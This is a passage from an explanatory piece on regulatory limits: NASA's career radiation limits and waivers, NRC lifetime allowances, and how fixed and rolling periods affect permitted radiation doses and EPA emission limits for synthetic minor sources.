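A limit on risk allows different doses depending on age and sex. Women live longer on average and have a higher risk of some radiation-induced cancers, including breast and thyroid cancer, and risk falls with age in both sexes. Under the old rule, a 55-year-old man could receive 400 mSv over a career and a 35-year-old woman only 120 mSv. The committee's report also gives a range from about 180 mSv for a 30-year-old woman to about 700 mSv for a 60-year-old man. The figures for women are inconsistent, since the 30-year-old should have a lower limit than the 35-year-old, but in both sets women and younger astronauts could spend far less time in space.

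NASA proposed to replace this with one limit of about 600 mSv for everyone, and the committee endorsed the proposal. NASA has since adopted 600 mSv. The calculation involved two changes:

- NASA used a 35-year-old woman, the person it considered most at risk, as the reference for all astronauts. On its own, this would have left her limit unchanged and lowered the limit for a 55-year-old man.
- NASA compared the average estimate of risk with 3%, in place of the 97.5th percentile. This raised the permitted dose for nearly everyone.

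The committee estimated that together the changes multiplied the limit by about 3 for a 35-year-old woman and about 1.5 for a 55-year-old man. NASA called its choice of reference person the most protective approach. That is true of the choice alone, but the overall change gave women equal access to missions by accepting more risk for them, and for most men too. The committee acknowledged that the higher risk seemed to conflict with NASA's commitment to ALARA. It still thought the limit defensible if equality of opportunity mattered more than an individual assessment of risk, and it asked NASA to publish its own ethical justification. NASA could have treated everyone equally and set a stricter limit by using an average risk of 1%.

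The change disadvantages some older men, because calculating their limits individually at the new average risk would allow them more than 600 mSv. The European, Canadian and Russian agencies set a single limit of 1,000 mSv regardless of age or sex. In 2021 Japan still based its limits on a 3% risk, which allowed from 500 mSv for the youngest women to 1,000 mSv for men over 46.

Before a mission, NASA adds the projected dose to the astronaut's past dose. If the total exceeds its 600 mSv limit, the agency must grant a waiver before the astronaut can fly. A 180-day lunar mission would add about 170 mSv, so an astronaut could fly three such missions but would need a waiver for a fourth.

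A mission to Mars would probably need waivers. The National Academies committee expected the dose to exceed NASA's career limit by up to 150%. It cites an older estimate that a 1,000-day expedition would give each astronaut 1,070 mSv, with a risk of fatal cancer of 4.2% for a 40-year-old man and 5.1% for a 40-year-old woman (plausible range for the woman 1.6% to 16.4%). The committee concluded that without better shielding or other protection, NASA would need one waiver for the mission and one for each astronaut. NASA would then decide what dose to accept for that mission, and the career limit would mainly ensure that it made the decision openly. The committee knew of no other space agency with a waiver procedure, although the others acknowledged that they might need one.

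### A lifetime allowance for exceptional jobs

The NRC's current rule, eCFR's *Planned special exposures*, allows American employers to use a planned special exposure to take a worker above the annual limit only where alternatives are unavailable or impractical. The employer must approve the exposure in writing beforehand, tell the worker the expected dose and risks, and find out the worker's lifetime dose to date. The employer must also report the exposure to the NRC and give the worker a written estimate of the dose within 30 days.

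The extra dose from planned special exposures may not exceed 50 mSv in a year or 250 mSv in a lifetime. Accidental doses above the ordinary limits count toward the same caps. A worker who once received 70 mSv in a year by mistake, 20 mSv above the limit, has 230 mSv of the lifetime allowance left for planned special exposures.

The rule excludes these doses from the ordinary count. A worker who has received the full 250 mSv can still receive 50 mSv in every later year, so the ceiling does not limit the total dose over a career, which could in principle reach 2,600 mSv. Reaching the ceiling has almost no effect on the worker, because it rules out only an exception that no employer has ever used.

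The Department of Energy has its own version with the same ceiling. The worker must consent in writing, according to the text on FindLaw, a legal reference site, and the department's headquarters must approve the exposure, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2014). The NRC requires employers to inform workers but does not mention consent.

A lifetime cap requires lifetime dose records, which American employers have little reason to collect. In 2007 the NRC stopped requiring employers to seek a worker's cumulative dose history unless they were authorising a planned special exposure, according to the final rule on govinfo. The extension the NRC proposed in 2026 would require only five years of records. It would not apply to the lens of the eye, because the risks there are uncertain, so an employer that wanted to exceed the lens limit would still have to use a planned special exposure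 and establish the worker's lifetime dose.

### The ICRP's case against lifetime caps

The ICRP raised three practical difficulties in 1990, besides its general concern that people use up a long-term allowance early. The NCRP, Germany and NASA have each partly addressed them.

It was unclear how a lifetime cap should apply to people who do radiation work for only part of their careers. Suppose the cap is 1,000 mSv and someone spends 8 years of a 47-year working life in a nuclear plant. The employer might claim the whole 1,000 mSv, or a regulator might allow only 8/47 of it, about 170 mSv. Germany gives everyone the same cap and relies on the annual limit of 20 mSv to protect people with short careers, who would receive at most 160 mSv in 8 years. The NCRP's allowance depends on a person's age, not their years of radiation work. NASA's astronauts all fly for only a small part of their lives,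 so its cap applies in full to a few intense exposures.

The ICRP also pointed out that a cap would not remove the need for short-term limits. Its risk estimates assumed doses spread fairly evenly over a working life, and a large dose in youth carries more risk than the estimates imply. Every organization that adopted a cap also kept short-term limits. The ICRP's point is a good reason not to rely on a cap alone, but it is not a reason to avoid adding one to an annual limit.

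How well an annual limit and a lifetime cap work together depends on their sizes. Under the NCRP's guideline, a worker can use up the starting allowance in less than five years and then be limited to 10 mSv a year for the rest of a career. Employers that want to keep experienced staff available for high-dose repairs would have to ration their doses from the start. In Germany, the ordinary annual limit makes the cap last at least twenty years, so employers have much longer to plan.

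It was still unclear what work a person could do after exceeding the cap. A lower annual limit means fewer people exceed it, and a continuing allowance of 10 mSv a year lets those who do keep doing some work, but some jobs involve higher doses than that. The ICRP could avoid the problem because its five-year limit made a cap unnecessary. Germany wanted a much lower career total than the ICRP, and NASA had no annual limit designed to control cancer risk, so both would have needed a substitute if they had dropped the cap.

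### Who bears the cost of a used-up limit

| Response | Example | Effect on the worker | Effect on the employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| End the exposure | Germany without consent or permission; NASA without a waiver | No further risk from the job, but loses the work | Loses an experienced person |
| Continue with consent | Germany, up to 10 mSv a year | Keeps the work and takes more risk | Keeps the worker, at a reduced dose |
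| Grant a waiver | NASA | Flies and takes more risk | Can go ahead with the mission, but must justify the decision |
| Investigate the workplace | ICRP | Keeps the work under the normal limits | Faces an inspection and perhaps costly changes |

Ending the exposure protects the worker's health but harms their livelihood. The worker may have had little control over the doses, which depend largely on the plant's design and which jobs the employer assigns. The employer also loses some expertise, but can usually hire someone else.

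When a worker reaches the lifetime cap, a replacement takes over the job and receives the dose. Under the linear model, 100 mSv carries the same total risk of cancer whether one person receives it or five people share it, so replacing a worker spreads the risk without reducing it. A less experienced replacement may take longer and receive a larger dose. Spreading the risk can still be worthwhile, since it prevents a few people from bearing most of it. But a cap reduces the total risk only if the prospect of losing staff leads the employer to install shielding or redesign the work.

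Allowing workers to continue if they consent lets them weigh their health against their income. At the ICRP's rate of 4% per sievert, another 10 mSv adds a 1 in 2,500 chance of fatal cancer, and ten years at that annual dose add 1 in 250. Many people might reasonably accept that to keep a skilled job. Their choice is less free if refusal means dismissal, as the Gesellschaft für Strahlenschutz feared at Wismut. A guarantee of other work at the same pay would make consent more convincing and move some of the cost to the employer, but the German provision on the career dose does not require one.

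With a waiver, NASA would decide whether to relax its own limit for a mission it wants to fly. The National Academies committee noted that NASA regulates itself, and that a few astronauts bear risks for the benefit of society as a whole. However, astronauts know far more about their risks than most workers do, and a waiver before launch at least requires someone to estimate the dose and take responsibility for it.

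The ICRP advised inspecting the installation and leaving the exposed worker's later dose unrestricted. It rejected penalties for the worker and recommended a medical examination if the dose is unknown or may be high. This approach focuses attention on whoever could have prevented the exposure, and workers have no reason to fear losing their jobs because of someone else's mistake.

The ICRP's response suits a limit that resets. A worker who receives 120 mSv in one fixed five-year period can begin the next with the full 100 mSv available, and the extra 20 mSv adds little to a career total. A lifetime cap never resets, so if a worker who has reached 400 mSv continues at 20 mSv a year, the total reaches 500 mSv after five more years, even if the regulator keeps inspecting the plant. Holding the total near the cap requires restricting that worker's dose, which the ICRP wanted to avoid.

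## How does a rolling twelve-month emission limit work?

A plant under a rolling twelve-month limit must keep its total emissions over any twelve consecutive months within a set tonnage. At the end of each month, the operator adds that month's emissions to the total and subtracts those from the same month of the previous year. Many American plants volunteer for an annual emission limit because it lets them avoid a slower and stricter permit process.

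The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which oversees the state and local agencies that issue most of these permits, has been wary of long averaging periods since the 1980s. In its guidance, the EPA prefers monthly limits and accepts twelve-month limits only for plants with a good reason, and only if the total is a rolling one. It also generally requires the permit to limit not just tonnage but something inspectors can easily check, such as fuel or hours of operation.

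### Why a plant asks for a limit

The stricter process applies to "major" sources. In areas that meet national air quality standards, the eCFR's *Prevention of significant deterioration of air quality* sets the threshold at 100 tons a year of a regulated pollutant for listed industries, such as steel mills, oil refineries and cement plants, and 250 tons for others. The owner of a new major source must install the best available pollution controls and show that the plant will not break any air quality standard. The owner must usually also collect a year of air monitoring data before applying, and the EPA then has up to a year to decide. An owner may therefore wait two years before starting construction, as the federal judge Alfred Arraj noted in *United States v. Louisiana-Pacific Corp* (1987).

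A plant counts as major if it could emit the threshold amount, even if its owner expects to emit far less. Two EPA officials, Hunt and Seitz (1989), in *Guidance on Limiting Potential to Emit in New Source Permitting*, gave the calculation as

potential to emit = emissions per hour at full capacity × share of capacity used × hours of operation

If the permit does not restrict the last two terms, the regulator assumes that the plant runs at full capacity all year. A company's plan to run the plant for fewer hours does not change this assumption, because only restrictions that regulators can enforce count.

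The EPA calls a plant that gets below the threshold this way a "synthetic minor" source (*Minor New Source Review Program Air Permitting Public Participation Requirements*, 2026). A "true minor" source would stay below the threshold without any restriction.

### One bad month

Suppose a plant belongs to an industry with a 100-ton threshold, and its permit allows 95 tons in any twelve consecutive months. It usually emits 7 tons a month, or 84 tons a year. Then its pollution controls fail and it emits 20 tons in one month. The twelve-month total becomes

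11 × 7 + 20 = 97 tons

which is 2 tons over the limit. If the plant goes back to 7 tons a month, each new 7-ton month replaces an old one and the total stays at 97. The plant is over its limit at twelve month-ends in a row, until the 20-ton month drops out of the count. The operator can end the breach much sooner by cutting emissions to 5 tons in the month after the failure.

| Month | Emissions, no cut | Twelve-month total | Emissions, with a cut | Twelve-month total |
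|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the failure | 7 | 84 | 7 | 84 |
| Month of the failure | 20 | 97 | 20 | 97 |
| 1 month later | 7 | 97 | 5 | 95 |
| 2 to 11 months later | 7 | 97 | 7 | 95 |
| 12 months later | 7 | 84 | 7 | 82 |
| 13 months later | 7 | 84 | 7 | 84 |

The cut brings the plant back into compliance, but for the next ten months it can emit no more than its usual 7 tons. Even a small second failure in that time would put it over the limit again.

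The plant breached its limit at the end of the month when the controls failed, and later cuts cannot undo that. The most a plant can emit in any month is the limit minus its total for the previous eleven months, which here is 95 − 77 = 18 tons. To stay within the limit despite a 20-ton month, the plant would have needed to emit no more than 75 tons over those eleven months. An operator who wants protection against accidents therefore has to keep emissions well below the limit in ordinary months.

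The plant exceeded its permit limit, which was 5 tons below the 100-ton threshold, but never emitted 100 tons in any twelve-month period.

An hourly limit would have revealed the problem sooner. Over a 30-day month, 20 tons is an average of about 56 pounds an hour, compared with about 19 in a usual month. If the permit had also set an hourly limit of 30 pounds, the plant would have exceeded it while the controls were down, even if the twelve-month total had stayed below 95 tons.

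### Why the EPA prefers one month

In January 1986, EPA staff from headquarters and all ten regional offices agreed that a month was the longest period they should normally accept for limits that keep a plant out of major source review. When one region asked about using a 365-day total recalculated daily, EPA explained its reasons in *Time Frames for Determination of Applicability to New Source Review* (1986).

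The main reason was that an annual limit could delay enforcement. The law required the EPA to send a notice of violation, and the agency could issue an order or sue only if the violation continued for more than 30 days after the notice. The EPA could establish a breach of a monthly limit within weeks, but it might have to wait most of a year for the total to exceed an annual limit.

A plant that emitted 8 tons every month under a limit of 95 tons per calendar year would exceed the limit only in the last days of December. The count would return to zero on 1 January, so by the time a notice arrived, the plant would be within its limit for the new year and would remain so until the following December. The EPA would have struggled to show that the violation had continued for 30 days after the notice.

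Arraj applied the 30-day requirement strictly in 1987. The EPA had claimed that a new factory in Colorado was a modification of an older, highly polluting waste burner on the same site. The company had dismantled the burner by the time the EPA sent its notice, so Arraj dismissed the claim.

A rolling total never resets. Under a rolling limit, the plant that emits 8 tons a month has a total of 96 tons at the end of every month, so the violation continues until its emissions fall. The EPA therefore accepted rolling periods of up to twelve months for plants that could not manage with a monthly limit, such as those with seasonal production.

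In 1990 Congress removed the requirement for a continuing violation, which weakens this part of the argument. But when a limit covers a long period, a regulator still has to wait for the total to build up before it can prove a breach.

Hunt and Seitz developed the policy in 1989. They wanted limits on production and operation to cover the shortest possible period, generally no more than a month. They allowed longer rolling limits mainly for plants whose production varied substantially and unpredictably from year to year, such as emergency boilers. They ruled out calendar-year limits on production or operation, so a plant with only a calendar-year limit would still count as major if it could exceed the threshold at full capacity.

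Hunt and Seitz gave the example of a boiler whose permit allowed 250,000 gallons of fuel a month, a sulphur content of 0.8%, and 8,000 hours of operation a year. The limit on hours made the permit ineffective because it covered a whole year. They suggested 666 hours a month instead. That adds up to 7,992 hours over twelve months, almost the same total, but an inspector could prove a breach after one month. The owner would lose some flexibility, since the boiler could no longer run for all 744 hours of a 31-day month.

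In 1991 the EPA's Midwest office asked whether nine types of plant could use a longer period. Rasnic (1992), in *Use of Long Term Rolling Averages to Limit Potential to Emit*, replied that no type qualified automatically and that each plant had to demonstrate its need. Five of the answers show where the EPA drew the line:

| Type of plant | Would it qualify for a long rolling period? |
|---|---|
| Emergency standby units | Yes, as the classic case of unpredictable use |
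| Boilers that burn oil when their gas supply is interrupted in winter | Typically, preferably with a record of unpredictable use |
| Seasonal food processors, such as sugar beet plants | Often, but a limit of zero for the idle months might work instead |
| Factories with unpredictable orders | Only with proof that past orders varied substantially |
| Printers of Christmas cards | Probably not, since they can predict the busy season and could have higher monthly limits for it |

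If an owner knows which months will be busy, the permit can set a different limit for each month, and an inspector can still check compliance monthly. A long rolling period is useful when nobody knows which months will be busy. By this reasoning, the case for a twelve-month limit is weak for the plant in the earlier example, which normally emits 7 tons every month. A regulator could hold it to a twelfth of 95 tons, or about 7.9 tons a month. The plant would exceed that limit by about 12 tons in the month of the failure, but it would comply again the next month without any special cuts.

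### Why a limit on tons is not enough

The Louisiana-Pacific case concerned two Colorado factories that made waferboard, a type of wood panel. State permits initially limited each factory to 78 tons of carbon monoxide and 101.5 tons of volatile organic compounds a year, far below the 250-ton threshold. After tests on the factories' chimneys in 1985, the EPA concluded that both could exceed the threshold. It sued the company for building them without major source permits. The company replied that the tonnage limits in its state permits kept each factory below 250 tons.

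Arraj rejected this defence, partly because the company had started building before the state issued the permits. The ruling also established that a blanket limit on tons emitted does not reduce a plant's potential to emit. Inspectors can check hours, fuel and output against production logs, purchasing records and the testimony of managers, but Arraj thought a blanket limit on emissions would be "virtually impossible to verify or enforce". The company's argument would also have exempted a factory that emitted more than 250 tons, as long as its permit forbade this.

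The evidence in the case supports Arraj's doubts about verification. A state engineer calculated that one factory could emit 78 tons of carbon monoxide a year, the company's consultant had projected 320.5 tons, and the state's later permit documents suggested 522.9 tons. The person who ran the chimney test had never done one before and admitted to mistakes that produced unusually large amounts of carbon monoxide.

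The state permits also limited fuel, output and hours, and Arraj accepted that these limits counted. The EPA had included them in its calculations and still got more than 250 tons. The experts disagreed so widely that Arraj left the question for a trial. The summary in EPA's *Opinion in U.S. v. Louisiana-Pacific Corporation* (1988) says the court found in 1988 that the company had broken the rules at one factory, but that the EPA had not proved its case about the other. The penalty was $65,000, although the company had gained nothing financially from the violation.

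Hunt and Seitz turned the ruling into instructions for permit writers. If a plant could exceed the threshold at full capacity, its permit had to limit production or operation as well as emissions, and the owner had to keep records that an inspector could check.

They illustrated this with a plant that can apply 15,000 gallons of coating a month, each gallon containing 3 pounds of volatile organic compounds. At full capacity it would emit 270 tons a year. A limit of 20.5 tons of emissions a month, or 246 tons a year, would not normally make it a minor source. A limit of 13,500 gallons of coating a month would, because it keeps emissions to 243 tons a year and inspectors can check how much the plant has used.

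The objection is weaker if a plant measures its emissions reliably. Hunt and Seitz allowed short-term emission limits, such as pounds per hour, where it was impractical to specify how the pollution controls should operate. The plant then had to monitor its emissions continuously, and the permit had to let regulators use the data to prove a violation. Hunt and Seitz also made an exception for coating plants with many unpredictable products, if the owner calculated emissions every day.

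### Sham permits

Even when a limit is easy to verify, an owner might accept a very tight one to begin construction quickly, while planning to have it relaxed once the plant is running. Hunt and Seitz called such a permit a "sham."

In one example, an owner wants to add a 12.5-megawatt generating unit to a plant that is already a major source. The owner accepts a limit of 240 hours of operation a year, or ten days. But the unit is designed for baseload use, meaning it supplies power more or less continuously, so the EPA would not believe that the owner intends to run it so little. It would treat the permit as void from the start, so the owner would have no valid permission to build.

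To establish what an owner really intends, Hunt and Seitz told investigators to look for:

- an application for a major source permit at about the same time as the minor one, or within the first year of operation
- loan or bond applications that promise more production than the permit allows, or a project that would lose money if it stayed within the permit for a year or more
- reports to shareholders or financial regulators that forecast higher production
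- statements to regulators about how the company plans to run the plant

Some owners accept a restriction in good faith and later find they cannot work within it. If relaxing the restriction would make the plant a major source, the federal rule applies the major source requirements as though construction had not yet begun, so the owner must install the best available controls.

This rule removes much of the benefit of a sham permit, and the EPA does not need to prove what the owner intended. But it cannot fully replace a review before construction, because the plant already exists by the time the owner asks to relax the limit, and a regulator may then find it much harder to reject the design or the site.

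### The first year

A new plant has no emissions from earlier months to include in a rolling total. The simplest solution is to add up all emissions since the limit took effect until the plant has a full year of data. A new plant with a 95-ton limit could then emit 20 tons in each of its first four months, leaving 15 tons for the other eight. Once it had emitted those, it would have to shut down for the rest of the year or break the limit.

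A rolling limit that starts from zero therefore works like a limit over a fixed period during its first year. It allows the kind of early accumulation that worried the ICRP when it considered long averaging periods for radiation workers. It also gives the regulator little to enforce in the first few months.

Rasnic recommended interim limits to deal with this. The method would depend on how close the plant's permitted emissions were to the threshold and how closely the regulator wanted to watch the plant. A permit could allow at most 30 tons in the first three months, 55 in the first six and 75 in the first nine. A plant that emitted 20 tons a month would then exceed the 30-ton limit in its second month.

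The Koch oil refinery in Minnesota suggested another method. It wanted one emission limit for 59 heaters and another for more than 150 storage tanks. It proposed a 365-day total for the heaters, recalculated every day, and was apparently willing to start that total with emission data from the previous year. Rasnic (1992), in *Policy Determination on Limiting Potential to Emit for Koch Refining Company's Clean Fuels Project*, counted this in favour of allowing the longer period, because the limit would be enforceable from the first day.

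If the plant in the earlier example used this method, it would count 77 tons from the previous eleven months and could emit 18 tons in its first month under the limit. The method works for existing equipment, such as Koch's heaters. A new plant would have to enter zero for every earlier month, so it would still need interim limits.

Koch also wanted to limit tons of emissions directly, without restricting how much each heater or tank could be used. Rasnic was willing to accept this if the refinery measured the fuel used by each heater, analysed the sulphur in its oil daily and calculated the tanks' emissions every day. Otherwise, the regulator would have to assume that the tanks were always used to the maximum.

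### Limits for a whole plant

Owners of existing major sources can ask for a plantwide applicability limit, which caps the whole plant's emissions of one pollutant in tons per year. The EPA explained in the Federal Register (2012) that the owner can then alter the plant without going through major source review each time, as long as emissions stay below the cap.

The regulator sets the cap at the plant's average annual emissions over a 24-month period plus the amount that the rules treat as a significant increase. For volatile organic compounds this amount is 40 tons a year, so a plant that averaged 300 tons a year would receive a cap of 340 tons. Its owner could add a production line that emits 60 tons a year by cutting more than 20 tons elsewhere in the plant.

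The eCFR text uses the simple method for the first year. For the first eleven months, the owner must show each month that emissions since the start date total less than the cap. After that, the total for the previous twelve months must be below the cap. The rule does not require interim limits. Early accumulation is less of a danger here than at a new plant, because the regulator sets the cap only slightly above what the plant already emits.

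The cap limits tons emitted, the kind of limit Arraj refused to count in 1987. But the owner must monitor all the equipment it covers, and the permit must specify how to convert the data into monthly and twelve-month totals. Emissions from startups, shutdowns and malfunctions count too, so an owner cannot leave out a month like the 20-ton one in the earlier example.

A plantwide limit lasts ten years, though the regulator can lower it during that time if necessary to protect air quality. If the owner does not renew it, the regulator divides the allowed emissions among the plant's equipment and gives each unit or group of units its own twelve-month rolling limit. The plantwide limit continues until the regulator has issued these separate limits. Major alterations then require the usual review again.

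### Whether the guidance still applies

The EPA still lists the 1986, 1989 and 1992 memos in its online index, *Limiting Potential to Emit (PTE) & Synthetic Minor Sources*, last updated in March 2026. But it warns there that the documents may not reflect its current views or have any legal effect, and that later rules or court decisions may have superseded them. Regulators can therefore still consult the one-month norm as advice, while the definition of potential to emit and the method for plantwide limits are in the federal rule itself.

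The EPA Office of Inspector General (2021), the agency's internal watchdog, recommended updating the guidance on making limits enforceable in practice. It also recommended new guidance on synthetic minor permits, and that recommendation remains open.

States must currently give the public 30 days to comment on a proposed permit for a minor source, including a synthetic minor one. In July 2026 the EPA proposed letting each state decide whether to invite comments, arguing that they are not generally necessary for meeting air quality standards.

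That argument is more convincing for true minor sources, which could not exceed the threshold anyway. A synthetic minor source avoids major review only because of the conditions in its permit. Public comment lets outsiders point out that a condition is impossible to check or that the owner is unlikely to follow it. The inspector general had wanted the EPA to ensure that all states followed the existing comment requirements for synthetic minor permits.

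### Operating hours in the European Union

The European Union's Directive 2010/75/EU on industrial emissions limits the operating hours of some older power plants and other large combustion plants. Hours are easy to verify, for the reasons Arraj gave. The directive has used a rolling limit for plants that run only occasionally and a cumulative cap for plants due to close.

An older plant qualifies for looser emission standards if it runs no more than 1,500 hours a year on a rolling five-year average. A coal plant within this limit may emit up to 800 milligrams of sulphur dioxide per cubic metre of exhaust gas. Older coal plants that run longer must meet limits of 200 to 400 milligrams, depending on their size.

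The average allows 7,500 hours in any five years. A plant that ran for 500 hours in each of the previous four years could run for 5,500 hours this year, for example if another power station broke down. The average does not by itself cap the hours in a single year, so it works like the ICRP's five-year limit without the 50 mSv annual maximum.

The cumulative cap was 17,500 operating hours between the start of 2016 and the end of 2023. Owners who promised in writing to stay within it did not have to meet the directive's new emission limits, but the limits in their old permits still applied. They had to report each year how many hours they had used. A plant that ran continuously would have used up its allowance by the end of 2017, while one that spread the hours evenly could have run for about 2,190 hours a year over the whole period.

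Unused hours expired at the end of 2023, and a plant that used up its hours early received no more. This limit caused less difficulty than the lifetime dose cap at Wismut, which the state imposed on miners who had already exceeded it. The plant owners chose their cap in advance, knew how many hours they had, and could plan for the closure.

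## How much does the choice of period change what is allowed?

A limit over fixed periods can let a person receive twice the intended amount in a short time, because they can receive one period's full allowance just before the count resets and the next period's just after. A rolling limit prevents most of this. Over a full career, both kinds of limit allow the same total dose. The same figure is also less strict when averaged over a longer period. If a regulator replaces an hourly limit on sulphur dioxide with a 30-day average, it typically has to lower the figure by 20 to 40% to keep it about as strict.

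### The boundary between two periods

Suppose the limits are 100 mSv in each fixed five-year block and 50 mSv in any year. A worker receives nothing for three years, then 50 mSv in each of the last two years of one block and the first two years of the next. Each block's total is 100 mSv, so the worker stays within both limits while receiving 200 mSv in four consecutive years. A rolling limit of 100 mSv in any five years would have allowed only 100 mSv over those four years.

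The worst case for other limits follows from the same reasoning. Take any N consecutive years, where N is no longer than a block, so that they cross at most one boundary. If k of the years come before the boundary, the dose in them cannot exceed the block limit B, or k times the single-year maximum m. The same applies to the N − k years after it. The most a worker can receive in N years is therefore the largest value, over all k from 0 to N, of

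min(B, km) + min(B, (N − k)m)

The total is largest when the years are split as evenly as possible. Moving a year from the longer side to the shorter one never lowers the total, since the longer side is the first to reach B. Under a rolling limit, a worker can receive at most min(B, Nm).

| Consecutive years | Most allowed with fixed blocks (mSv) | Most allowed with a rolling limit (mSv) |
|---|---|---|
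| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 150 | 100 |
| 4 | 200 | 100 |
| 5 | 200 | 100 |

The 50 mSv annual maximum limits how quickly a worker can accumulate dose, but it does not lower the five-year worst case. Without it, a worker could receive 200 mSv in two days, the last day of one five-year period and the first day of the next. Lowering the maximum to 40 mSv would cut the worst case to 180 mSv, and lowering it to 30 mSv would cut it to 150 mSv. At 20 mSv the worst case would fall to 100 mSv, but the limit would then be an ordinary annual one, without the flexibility of a five-year period.

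Calendar years also have fixed boundaries, so the doses in the four-year example could fall within little more than two years if the first 50 mSv came on 31 December and the last on 1 January.

Even a rolling limit has this weakness if it moves forward a whole year at a time. A worker could receive 50 mSv on 31 December 2026, 50 mSv during 2027 and 50 mSv on 1 January 2031. The totals for 2026–2030 and 2027–2031 are both 100 mSv, but the worker has received 150 mSv in just over four years. If the employer updated the five-year count every month, the worker could receive 150 mSv only over at least 59 months, almost the intended five years.

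### The total over a career

A working life of 47 years contains nine runs of five years, with two years left over. Under a rolling limit, the worker can receive 100 mSv in each run and 50 mSv in each of the two remaining years:

9 × 100 + 2 × 50 = 1,000 mSv

Fixed blocks allow the same total whenever the career begins. Someone who starts in the last year of a block works for that year, nine full blocks and one more year, and can receive 50 + 900 + 50 = 1,000 mSv. A worker who repeatedly receives 50 mSv in each of two years and nothing in the next three reaches 1,000 mSv under either rule. Over a full career, the choice affects how closely doses can be bunched but not the total allowed.

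The totals can differ for shorter careers, because a few years of work may span the boundary between two blocks. The table assumes that the worker starts at the point in a block that allows the largest dose.

| Length of career | Most allowed with fixed blocks (mSv) | Most allowed with a rolling limit (mSv) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 200 | 100 |
| 10 years | 300 | 200 |
| 20 years | 500 | 400 |
| 47 years | 1,000 | 1,000 |

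The difference is never more than one block's allowance, which is 100 mSv. At the ICRP's rate of 4% per sievert, that extra dose adds a 0.4% chance of fatal cancer. It matters most to people who do high-dose work for a few years and then leave, because it can double their total dose.

### How four legal systems define the five years

The ICRP and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which publishes safety standards for governments, both leave regulators to define the ICRP's five-year period. In guidance quoted in the Japanese National Institute of Public Health's *5年間の始期* (2013), the agency suggests a rolling five-year period that always ends with the current year, but lets regulators use another convention if they define it clearly.

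**European Union.** *Council Directive 2013/59/Euratom* (2013) sets an ordinary limit of 20 mSv in any single year. The 50 mSv and 100 mSv figures given earlier for the EU belong to an exception. In special circumstances, or in situations that national law specifies, the authority may allow up to 50 mSv in a year if the rolling average over "any five consecutive years" does not exceed 20 mSv. The Council of the European Union wrote in the preamble that five-year averaging should no longer be needed outside such special circumstances.

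The average includes the years in which the worker exceeded 20 mSv. A worker can receive 50 mSv this year only if they received no more than 50 mSv in the previous four years combined. Someone who received 20 mSv in each of those years could receive only 20 mSv this year. After a year at 50 mSv, a worker can average at most 12.5 mSv a year over the next four.

In Britain, *The Ionising Radiations Regulations 2017* also set an ordinary limit of 20 mSv per calendar year. The alternative is 100 mSv in "any period of five consecutive calendar years", with at most 50 mSv in any one year, so the five-year period rolls forward each January. An employer can use the five-year limit only after showing the regulator that the annual limit is impracticable for a particular employee's work. The employer must also consult the employee, explain the decision in writing and normally give the regulator 28 days'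 notice. If the employee appears to have received more than 20 mSv in a calendar year, the employer must investigate whether the five-year total is likely to stay within the limit.

Switching between the five-year and annual limits can also allow a higher total dose than either limit would alone. An employee who received 50 mSv in each of two years would have used the full five-year allowance of 100 mSv and could receive no more for the next three years. If the employer then went back to the annual limit, the employee could receive 20 mSv in each of those three years, for a five-year total of 160 mSv. The regulator can prevent this by making the employer delay the change.

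Under British law, some people exposed to radiation by another person's medical treatment may receive up to 5 mSv in any five consecutive calendar years, instead of the public's usual limit of 1 mSv a year. Because they have no annual maximum, they could receive all 5 mSv at once.

**Canada.** Canada's *Radiation Protection Regulations* (2000) limit doses to 50 mSv a year and to 100 mSv in each fixed block of five calendar years. The first block began on 1 January 2001 and the current one on 1 January 2026. A worker could therefore receive 50 mSv in each year from 2024 to 2027, or 200 mSv in four years. An employer may shift the end of a period by up to two weeks to match the day when workers hand in their dosimeters, which record their doses.

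For the partial year before the first block, the Government of Canada reduced the annual limit in proportion to the number of days left in 2000. With half the year left, the limit would have been about 25 mSv.

In Japan, hospitals use fixed five-year blocks counted from 1 April 2001, according to the National Institute of Public Health. JAEA, the national atomic energy agency, gives the same starting date for radiation workers. But the labour ministry lets each employer choose the starting date for a workplace (厚生労働省, *労働安全衛生規則及び電離放射線障害防止規則の一部を改正する省令の施行等について* (2001)). The 50 mSv annual limit then runs from the same date. When someone joins partway through a block, the new employer must use the worker's earlier records to check the dose since that block began.

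Different starting dates could weaken the limit for people who change jobs. Suppose a worker receives 50 mSv in each of two years at one plant, then moves to a second plant on the day its new block begins. The second employer's check doesn't count the earlier dose, so the worker can receive another 100 mSv there. If the worker receives 50 mSv in each of the next two years and then moves to a third plant in the same way, the total could reach 250 mSv in five years, which is more than a single set of fixed blocks would ever allow. This could happen only if the dates lined up and the employers applied only the check in the ministry's notice. A common starting date would prevent it.

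| Where | Definition of the five years | Fixed or rolling | Most allowed in five consecutive years |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union, by exception | Any five consecutive years | Rolling | 100 mSv |
| Britain, by exception | Any five consecutive calendar years | Rolling, in steps of a year | 100 mSv |
| Canada | Blocks from 1 January 2001 | Fixed | 200 mSv |
| Japan, hospitals | Blocks from 1 April 2001 | Fixed | 200 mSv |
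| Japan, labour rules | Blocks from a date the employer sets | Fixed | 200 mSv at one workplace |

### Are simpler records worth the doubling?

Fixed blocks make doses easier to track. Canadian employers can ask workers for their doses in the current year and the current block, and need nothing older. In the first year of a block, a new employer needs no doses from earlier years. Under a rolling limit, the employer always needs the previous four annual doses.

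That is still only four numbers per worker, and an employer using fixed blocks needs two on average. Japan also avoids most of the adding up. Its labour ministry does not require a five-year total for anyone who stays within 20 mSv in every year of the block, since five such years cannot total more than 100 mSv. Once a worker exceeds 20 mSv in a year, the ministry recommends that each year the employer calculate the worker's total since the start of the block. This shortcut would work just as well with a rolling limit, and few workers anywhere receive 20 mSv in a year.

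With fixed five-year blocks, how much more radiation a worker may receive after a dose depends on when in the block the dose occurred. A worker who receives 100 mSv in the first two years of a block may receive no more for the next three, while one who receives it in the last two years may receive another 50 mSv the following year. In Japan, the blocks reset every fifth April, so employers and workers could know the date in advance. The difference between the two workers' limits has no medical basis, and an employer can exploit it by scheduling high-dose repairs on both sides of the reset.

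Under the linear model, the doubling doesn't change the risk over a full career, because risk depends on the total dose, which stays the same. A dose of 200 mSv spread over several years is also far below the thresholds for sterility and reduced blood formation. But short careers are common enough to matter, and a rolling limit protects those workers while requiring about two extra numbers for each. It is the better choice unless old records are missing or unreliable. The case for rolling limits is stronger for air pollution, because calendar-year limits also made it difficult for the EPA to prosecute violations.

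### How much stricter must a longer average be?

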